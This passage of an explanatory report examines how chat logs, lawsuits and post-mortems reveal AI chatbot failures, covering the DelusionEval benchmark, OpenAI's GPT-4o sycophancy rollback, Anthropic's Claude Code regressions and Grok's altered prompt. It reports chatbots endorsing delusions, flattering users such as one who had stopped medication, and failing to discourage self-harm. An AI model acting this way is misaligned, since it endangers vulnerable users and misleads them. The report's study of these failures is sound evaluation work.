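The collection also cannot show that the chatbot caused the harm. Moore and colleagues had no medical records and no comparison group of people who used ChatGPT just as heavily without becoming deluded. Some participants may have been ill already. The codes describe behaviour that also occurs in harmless chats, such as role-play, and the researchers say their list is not a test for delusion. The collection contains too few chats with GPT-5 to compare it fairly with its predecessor, GPT-4o.

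A small sample is still enough to show that something happens. If one genuine log shows a chatbot encouraging a man to take revenge, the chatbot's developer has a failure to investigate. Companies can also use the study's definitions to search their own conversations, provided that people check the results. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These borderline cases would supply much of the comparison that the study lacks.

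### DelusionEval: turning donated logs into a test

A developer that reads these logs will want to know whether its current model would do the same. In August 2026 the group published a test for this, which Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, built from the histories of 18 of these users. It works as follows:

1. The researchers cut the logs into excerpts of up to 20 messages and chose those that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours. They ended up with 589 different excerpts.
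2. They give the model being tested the user's first message from an excerpt, and it writes a reply.
3. They then give it the first message, the *original* chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and it writes another reply. They continue in this way to the end of the excerpt.
4. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each reply shows the behaviour.

If an excerpt has ten user messages and three of the replies endorse a delusion, the score is 30%. The model's own replies aren't added to the context, so every model answers the same user messages. The drawback is that a model can't steer the conversation somewhere better. Its reply to the second message might have calmed the user, but the third message still comes from a user whom GPT-4o has just encouraged.

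DelusionEval uses excerpts chosen because they went badly, whereas OpenAI's replay method starts from a random sample of chats. DelusionEval's percentages therefore don't measure how often ordinary users encounter these failures.

The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The table shows a selection. High numbers are bad in the first two results columns and good in the third.

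| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, low reasoning | 19.4% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
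| Original replies in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but newer and larger models were not always safer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 in all three columns. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Letting GPT-5.4 reason longer before answering made no difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

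Every model endorsed fewer delusions than the original chatbot, but this comparison overstates their improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet its rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85.4% to 36.7% when the researchers ran it again. Much of the fall probably comes from the researchers choosing excerpts where the chatbot had failed, because a model that answers partly at random will often do better on a second try. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and its saved memories about the user, which may have made the original replies worse. The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a better baseline for a developer's new model than the original replies.

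For anyone who tests chatbots, the most useful result is that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies more often when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional replies also increased by about four percentage points for every 100 extra messages, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A company that tests only short conversations will overestimate how safe its model is for the people in most danger.

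The scores depend heavily on a few people and on the judge. The self-harm column uses 40 excerpts from six users. However, removing any one participant did not reverse the main comparisons between models. The judge, GPT-5.1, comes from OpenAI, and another company's model might grade OpenAI's models differently.

Testing the web product would come closer to what users get. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers on the web with those from the API, but they used invented conversations and compared the answers by hand. A full run of DelusionEval, by contrast, cost between $34 and $228 per model, so a developer could afford one before every release.

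### Chat logs in court: Raine v. OpenAI

Donated chat histories contain what the user and the chatbot wrote. A lawsuit can also reveal what the company's systems recorded about the conversation as it happened.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that the systems never ended a conversation.

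If these numbers are right, the rise in flags matters more than any single flag. Most flags for a rare problem are wrong, so a company has some excuse for not acting on one message with a score of 55%. That excuse is much weaker when the same account produces 20 flags a week and the number is growing. A classifier that scores each message separately will miss this pattern unless someone adds up the scores for each user.

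In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said that his full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards. It also accused the family of quoting the chats selectively, and filed the transcripts with the court under seal.

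Both sides' counts could be correct. ChatGPT may have recommended a crisis line 100 times and still have said dangerous things in between. To judge how much weight to give each count, readers would need to see the messages in order, along with what Raine wrote after each one. Sealing the transcripts protects his privacy, but it leaves the public with only the excerpts chosen by each side's lawyers.

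Word counts have a similar weakness. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Habib believes the chatbot taught his son that a character like his was bound to suffer. The count shows that the subject came up repeatedly, but not who raised it or what ChatGPT said about it.

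No verdict has settled these questions. In February 2026, a San Francisco court combined Raine with 11 other cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that much may depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, since product liability law does not cover services. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. In late 2026, KQED reported that the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

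A ruling that lets a lawsuit continue doesn't confirm the complaint's claims about the chats. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit to continue over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge was deciding whether the case could run alongside another about the same deaths.

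### How private chats reached search engines

In July 2025, people found that Google's search results included thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health or work. The users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable, but many apparently had not understood what this meant. OpenAI removed the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Those users had pressed a share button, and xAI had not warned them that this could make their chats searchable.

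Shared Claude conversations appeared in search results in July 2026. Anthropic had a robots.txt file, which asks search engines not to read certain pages of a site, but a search engine that obeys the file can still list a page's address if it finds a link to it elsewhere, for example in a Reddit post. Anyone who clicks on the result can read the chat.

To keep a page out of search results, a company has to put a *noindex* tag, a request not to list the page, on the page itself. Search engines must read the page to find the tag, so also blocking the page with robots.txt can keep the tag from working. A company should let search engines read shared pages and put the tag on every one, or require visitors to sign in.

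Removing a page from Google doesn't delete copies saved elsewhere. Web archives and individual collectors saved many of the ChatGPT conversations before OpenAI acted, and users who delete the original link have no control over those copies. Researchers who use such a collection are reading chats by people who agreed at most to share a link, and who often meant to send it to one friend.

### Consent and the other people in the log

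People who donate their chat histories also donate what they wrote about other people. A user in a crisis may describe a wife's affair or a colleague's illness, though neither the wife nor the colleague has agreed to take part in a study. Removing names offers limited protection, because the wife will still recognise the story. It also offers limited protection to participants who have appeared in the news, since a reader can match the events in an excerpt to a newspaper article.

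The researchers used several safeguards that others who collect logs could copy. A university ethics board approved the work. Every survey question was optional, and SPIRALS, the group's recruitment site, lets people describe their experience without handing over a transcript. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its members' logs before the researchers saw them.

For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues first ran software that replaces names and other identifying details with invented ones. Eight team members then read the candidate excerpts and removed what the software had missed. People can do this for 20 messages but not reliably for several hundred, so the group has not released the longer conversations. Some of the invented names came with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and might allow a model to detect that it is being tested.

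Researchers must apply for the excerpts. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) forbids them to share the data, try to identify anyone, or link the data to other sources in ways that could reveal a participant's identity. They must report leaks and destroy their copies if the agreement ends. The agreement permits only non-commercial scientific research, so a company that wanted to run the test before each release would probably need separate permission.

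The agreement has no procedure for participants who change their minds. Stanford could presumably stop supplying their excerpts, but it would struggle to retrieve every copy already downloaded and could not withdraw quotations from a published paper. Anyone who collects chat logs should explain these limits before users upload a file, and give them time to remove conversations they would not want a stranger to read.

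## Tracing complaints to a cause

A chat log can show that an assistant's answers went wrong, but the cause often lies in something the log doesn't record, such as a server, a default setting or a line in the system prompt. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of searching for such causes, one about Claude in August and September 2025 and one about its programming tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Both times, three separate changes overlapped, which made the complaints look inconsistent, and users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes.

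### The three faults of 2025

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted.

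The corrupted output came from a faulty configuration on one type of chip, Google's TPU. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely belong in the answer, which produced the Thai characters in English replies and obvious errors in code.

The compiler bug goes back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed its effects and added a workaround. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip. On the TPUs, it ran some of the steps that choose Claude's next word at a higher numerical precision than others. Two steps could then rank different words as most probable, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped.

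In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut that quickly finds the most probable words. Under some conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The failures could depend on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

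### Why tests missed what users noticed

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a small trial release. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still get the test question right. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary a lot by chance.

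Noise matters because misrouting can barely change the average score. Suppose Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly, and misrouting a request lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. Anthropic has not published the real figure. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points, from 80% to 79.84%.

A tester gives n questions to the old version and n to the new one. The measured difference has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy. If the tester wants the true fall, d, to equal two standard errors, each version needs

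n = 8p(1 − p)/d² = (8 × 0.8 × 0.2)/0.0016² = 500,000 questions.

Even then, the measured difference would be below two standard errors about half the time. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, and 1,250 questions per version would have been enough. A tester who compared the wrong servers directly with the right ones would have needed fewer than 50 questions for each. The fault was hard to detect mainly because the average combined a few bad answers with many good ones.

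Some users were much better placed than the testers to notice the problem. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-ups too. In the example, a user stuck on such a server would see Claude fail about 20 of 50 tasks instead of the usual 10, and would probably notice within a day or two. Most other users would see no change.

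Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. This should help detect routing faults, because the test questions can be misrouted just as users' requests can. Detection will still depend partly on asking enough questions and comparing results from different servers before averaging them.

### Contradictory reports and restricted conversations

Each fault had its own symptoms, which varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The corrupted output affected neither platform. A programmer using Claude through Google could therefore truthfully report no problems in the same week that another, using Claude Code directly, had serious ones.

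Anthropic saw online complaints jump on 29 August but did not immediately connect them to the routine traffic change made that day. It had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes.

Comparing the bad conversations might have revealed what they had in common, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited access to them. Anthropic describes those limits as one of several difficulties and calls its reliance on noisy tests the more fundamental problem.

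Engineers can do part of this work without reading any text. A company that records which server, chip and software version handled each request can compare the share of thumbs-down ratings across them. A high share on the servers for long conversations would have pointed towards the misrouting. Anthropic has promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, but it has not described them in detail.

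### The three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code users began complaining again of a decline in quality in March 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the decline to three changes to the product. The underlying models had not changed, and the problems did not affect customers who used them through the API.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude reasoned less before acting, unless the user changed the setting |
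| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but it decided that the gain in speed was worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find. Most people still stayed on the default, and Anthropic eventually reversed the decision.

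Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and the extra processing probably used up customers' usage limits faster.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce. One ran only on internal systems, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its newer model, Opus 4.7, later found the bug when asked to review the faulty code with enough of the surrounding software, but Opus 4.6 did not.

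The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (single actions, such as reading or editing a file) and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each did, and used a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

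Independent testing had the same weaknesses. The site MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and reports any significant change in its success rate. In early April, it reported nothing unusual. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 percentage points to count as significant in a sample of 50 tasks, or 4.8 points in a sample of 350. The instruction to write less lasted only four days, or about 200 tasks, so a drop would have had to reach six or seven points to count. The tests probably never left a session idle for an hour, in which case running more tasks would not have helped detect the clearing bug.

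Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online, writing that they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". An engineer can learn very little from a complaint that Claude has become stupid, but can run an example on different versions if the user includes the steps that led to it.

### What Laurenzo's logs measured

The best-known public evidence was issue 42796 in Claude Code's repository on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that readers traced the account that filed it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. The full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers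 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude wrote the report's text, and one reader on Hacker News compared this to checking a broken calculator with the same calculator. The objection is fair for the report's explanations but much weaker for its counts, because a short script can count how often a file was read before an edit, and anyone with the session files could repeat the count.

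The table is good evidence that Claude's behaviour in these projects changed, but the exact size of the change is less certain. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the earliest period, compared with about 15,000 in the last, and most of the January logs were missing. Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days by default, according to Vanik's comment in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. A user who suspects a decline can preserve the remaining logs by copying them immediately.

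Some of the report's other figures are unreliable. For example, a script that detected Claude trying to stop early or blame a fault on someone else fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the team wrote the script in response to those problems, so it presumably did not exist during the earlier, good period. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison.

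The report also claims that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, although the user typed about the same number of prompts. It lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests for February. Almost every prompt needs at least one request, so many of February's requests must be missing from the count. *Thinking Depth Regression* repeats the 80-fold figure as a finding.

The team also changed how it worked. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March it began running five to ten or more across ten projects. A user with less attention for each session might correct Claude later and interrupt it more often, even if the model had stayed the same.

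Several people in the Hacker News thread had noticed no decline, and some of them said they gave Claude small, carefully planned tasks. Another commenter found he was swearing at Claude about twice as often per message as before, and concluded: "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has." A chat log records both sides of a conversation, so an investigator has to work out which one changed.

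### The dispute over the cause

Laurenzo's report argued that Claude had changed because Anthropic had reduced its reasoning, and that hiding the reasoning from users had concealed the reduction. In the team's logs, the share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% by 12 March. It passed half on 8 March, the day when users independently reported a decline.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed this inference. On Hacker News, as bcherny, he said that the new setting was a "UI-only change" that hid the reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Because the hidden text was also missing from the local logs, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had not taken place.

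The report partly answered this objection. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and longer reasoning has a longer signature. Across 7,146 blocks where the team could see both, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.97. Using the signatures, the report estimated that the typical length of Claude's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. The reasoning was not hidden until March, so hidden text cannot explain this fall.

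Cherny pointed to two other changes. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain shorter reasoning by late February. Cherny therefore accepted that reasoning could have become shorter, but he did not accept that hiding it was the cause.

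Vanik also suspected Anthropic of rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. His report says that the gap between the best and worst hours of the day grew from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold, but the best hour had only 13 samples. Without the two hours with 50 samples or fewer, the gap is about 2.6-fold again. Reasoning was also shorter on average in the evening and at night than during working hours, the opposite of what many users suspected. Anthropic denies that it intentionally degrades its models, and these logs contain little evidence against that.

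A chat log can show quite precisely when a chatbot's behaviour changed. To explain the change, an investigator must either know what the company altered or vary one setting while keeping the rest the same. Outsiders can vary some settings, such as reasoning effort, but they can't control the company's servers or hidden experiments.

Cherny could see both the conversations and the company's technical records. One user had sent in five sessions as feedback and posted the reference numbers, which allowed him to read them despite Anthropic's privacy rules. Cherny read all five and reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, and was correct on the turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little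 reasoning, and suggested switching it off.

This was a plausible cause, but five conversations from one unhappy user were not enough to confirm it. Cherny did not say how often Claude had answered correctly without reasoning. Of the users who tried his suggestion, one reported a huge improvement and another got similarly poor answers.

### What the post-mortem confirmed

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, before the post-mortem, Anthropic had defended its changes as responses to user feedback. In the post-mortem, Anthropic accepted that the decline was real and that lowering the default effort had been a mistake. It also confirmed that Claude had been losing its earlier reasoning in some sessions, though because of a bug that Laurenzo's report had not identified. The post-mortem did not support the claims about secret rationing or list adaptive thinking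 among the causes.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes, although the post-mortem does not verify every claim. The symptoms do match, but the dates match much less well. In her logs, the number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the first change in the post-mortem. The clearing bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to write less came after they ended.

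The lower default effort fits the later part of the decline better. But Vanik wrote on Hacker News that he had seen shallow reasoning even with effort set to the maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If he used those settings throughout, neither change explains what he saw. The largest drop in the logs still has no confirmed cause. The arrival of Opus 4.6 is an obvious candidate because of its timing, but testing this would require running the old and new models on the same tasks.

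An official explanation can also lead people to give up a sound finding. Another user, Sean Swanson, analysed 119,866 requests and found that on 6 March Claude Code began keeping much of its temporarily stored text for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was intentional. After the post-mortem, *Thinking Depth Regression* abandoned deliberate cost-saving as the explanation and attributed the same symptoms to the clearing bug. But that bug began on 26 March, almost three weeks too late to have caused the change Swanson found.

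Anthropic's handling of the GitHub issue probably made the diagnosis harder to follow. Cherny closed the issue as completed after his first reply, then reported his suspicion about adaptive thinking on Hacker News, where many people who had read the issue would not have seen it. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes users who felt that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Keeping an issue open until the company has confirmed a cause gives people with contrary evidence a clear place to post it.

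### The order of checks

Suppose the railway's assistant starts inventing trains more often, and complaints rise. An investigator can look for the cause in six steps.

1. *Date the onset.* Count complaints as a share of conversations, because a busier assistant will attract more complaints even if it gets no worse. Note every later jump as well as the first rise, since a second change may have made the problem worse, as happened to Anthropic on 29 August 2025.
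2. *List the changes.* Include anything that went live shortly before each jump, such as a new prompt, a different default or an experiment on some users. Routine maintenance belongs on the list too. The railway should also ask the model's developer for its own list, because the railway may have changed nothing.
3. *Split by version and platform.* Compare complaint rates between models, apps, servers and settings before calculating any average. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing ChatGPT's personalities. If the invented trains appear only in the railway's phone app, the timetable lookup in that app is a better suspect than the model.
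4. *Reproduce the failure.* Use the version that the public has, with the same hidden text and settings, and recreate what the user did beforehand. A tester looking for the clearing bug had to leave Claude Code idle for more than an hour.
5. *Revert the change.* Undoing one change at a time gives the clearest evidence of the cause, but users may be suffering in the meantime. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the suspect code anyway. This was sensible, although it left Anthropic less sure whether Sonnet 4 had ever had the bug.
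6. *Confirm the fix.* Run the failing example again and check that complaints return to their earlier level for every model and platform. After withdrawing the code from Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed similar complaints about Opus 3 and withdrew it there eight days later. If complaints continue after the fix has reached everyone, another item on the list may also be at fault.

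## Telling the public what went wrong

Once the railway knows why its assistant tells passengers about trains that don't exist, it has to decide what to disclose to them. Companies mostly make this decision themselves, because legal duties to report failures are generally owed to authorities, not the public. They can disclose a failure in several ways, each of which tends to leave something out.

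| Form | What it usually contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member's post | A quick acknowledgement, perhaps with a suspected cause | The company's confirmation and any later correction |
| Status page | Times of outages and errors | Answers that arrive on time but are wrong or flattering |
| Changelog | Changes the company made on purpose | Side effects, and changes that seemed too small to list |
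| Post-mortem | Dates, cause and fix | How many people suffered harm, and the data behind the account |
| System card | Tests of a new model before release | Failures after release, and updates too small to get a card |
| Published system prompt | Standing instructions for one product | Instructions for tools, users' memories and the effects of training |

Few developers publish system prompts. Anthropic has done so since 2024, but without the descriptions of Claude's tools, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none as of July 2025. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute also found none for the leading models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Even a complete prompt helps explain only the failures that the prompt caused. If the fault came from training, the prompt may look harmless.

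### A checklist for judging a disclosure

A good disclosure lets readers work out whether the failure affected them and whether to believe the company's account. It should answer the seven questions below, which are shown with answers the railway might write.

1. *Onset.* When did the failure begin and end? "From 3 to 11 June."
2. *Detection.* When did the company learn of it, and how? "A passenger reported it on 5 June."
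3. *Number affected.* "About 400 people received a wrong time."
4. *Cause.* "The assistant made up a time whenever its timetable lookup failed."
5. *Harm.* "At least 30 people missed the last train."
6. *Remedy.* "The assistant now admits when a lookup fails. We are refunding hotel bills."
7. *Evidence an outsider can check.* "Here are our test questions, with the answers from before and after the fix."

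Together, the dates of onset, detection and publication show how long the failure went unnoticed and how long the company knew about it before telling the public.

A railway company can't publish its passengers' chats as evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep and show to investigators on request. Under this approach, the railway could publish its test questions and let an auditor read the conversations.

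The scores below give two points for a specific answer to each of seven questions, one for a partial answer and none for no answer, so the maximum is 14. Other readers might set some scores a point higher or lower. The total measures how much a company disclosed, so a detailed account can score high even if it is wrong.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

By spring 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved further training, in which several reward signals scored the model's answers and the model became more likely to write the kind that scored well. The signals covered qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked the answer, and OpenAI decided how much each signal counted.

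For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.0, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

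The GPT-4o update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing the results with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

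The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on users' thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A flattering model would do well in both the training and the test. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

### The screenshots and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. Users soon posted screenshots on Reddit and X. In one, ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025).

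VentureBeat notes that one user who received such support was only pretending to have paranoid delusions, so the screenshot can't show harm to that user. It is still good evidence of the failure, since ChatGPT couldn't distinguish the pretense from real delusions and might have given the same answer to someone who was ill.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

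Some staff commented before OpenAI had fully explained the failure. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models there, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. She said system prompts were too blunt for steering subtle behaviour and accepted that her team had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In its full account, OpenAI blamed training and mentioned the system prompt only as part of the repair. McLaughlin may have been right that the prompt contributed, but anyone who read only his post would have thought that editing a few lines could solve the problem.

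### Scoring OpenAI's two statements

OpenAI published OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* late on 29 April and the fuller account on 2 May.

| Question | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 1: "last week's" update | 2: rollout on 24 and 25 April |
| Detection | 0 | 1: by Sunday, from internal signals and user feedback, with no mention of the screenshots |
| Number affected | 0 | 1: the rollout was complete, but no figure |
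| Cause | 1: too much focus on short-term feedback | 2: changes to the reward signals, and why the tests missed the result |
| Harm | 1: possible distress | 1: possible risks to mental health, but no cases |
| Remedy | 1: rollback and general plans | 2: prompt change, rollback and specific changes to launches |
| Checkable evidence | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 9 |

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the shorter statement "relatively thin" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). He was much happier with the longer one that followed, which he compared to a good post-mortem of an outage (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). On the same scale, Anthropic's post-mortems score 12 for the 2025 faults and 11 for the Claude Code faults, mainly because Anthropic was more open about how it had learned of the problems and gave outsiders more detail to test.

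Readers of both OpenAI statements can't tell exactly what changed. On 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it trains its models, but on 2 May it said this update had added a signal based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had not used the ratings this way before, though it may have used them in some other way.

In a Georgetown Law brief that July, four former US government technologists listed what else was missing. OpenAI had not disclosed who approved the launch, how the update scored on its internal measures, or what score would have stopped it. It had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. The technologists also asked how OpenAI had informed users who received such answers. Users whom ChatGPT had praised for stopping their medication most needed a warning, but they were unlikely to be reading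 OpenAI's news page.

The rollback also removed less of the problem than the statements implied. The puzzling emails that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe date from March, before the April update, and Allan Brooks's case dates from May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. ChatGPT could evidently feed a delusion without that update. Yet on 29 April OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior", and many probably took this to mean that the danger had passed.

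### Grok's replies in May and July 2025

xAI's Grok answers people on X from its own account, where anyone can read the replies. A journalist doesn't need a user's screenshot to show that Grok wrote something, at least until someone deletes the post. xAI can also count the bad replies more easily than OpenAI can count flattering ones.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and telling users that its creators had instructed it to accept the idea as real. Grok had access to its own system prompt, and its claim was at least partly right. According to xAI's statement, reported in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning.

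xAI did not name the person or quote the added instructions. It wrote only that they directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". This was a familiar explanation, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. Grok had meanwhile questioned how many people died in the Holocaust, and xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The statement scores 6, with full marks only for onset and remedy.

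Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises xAI made in response. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would stop employees from changing prompts without review. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

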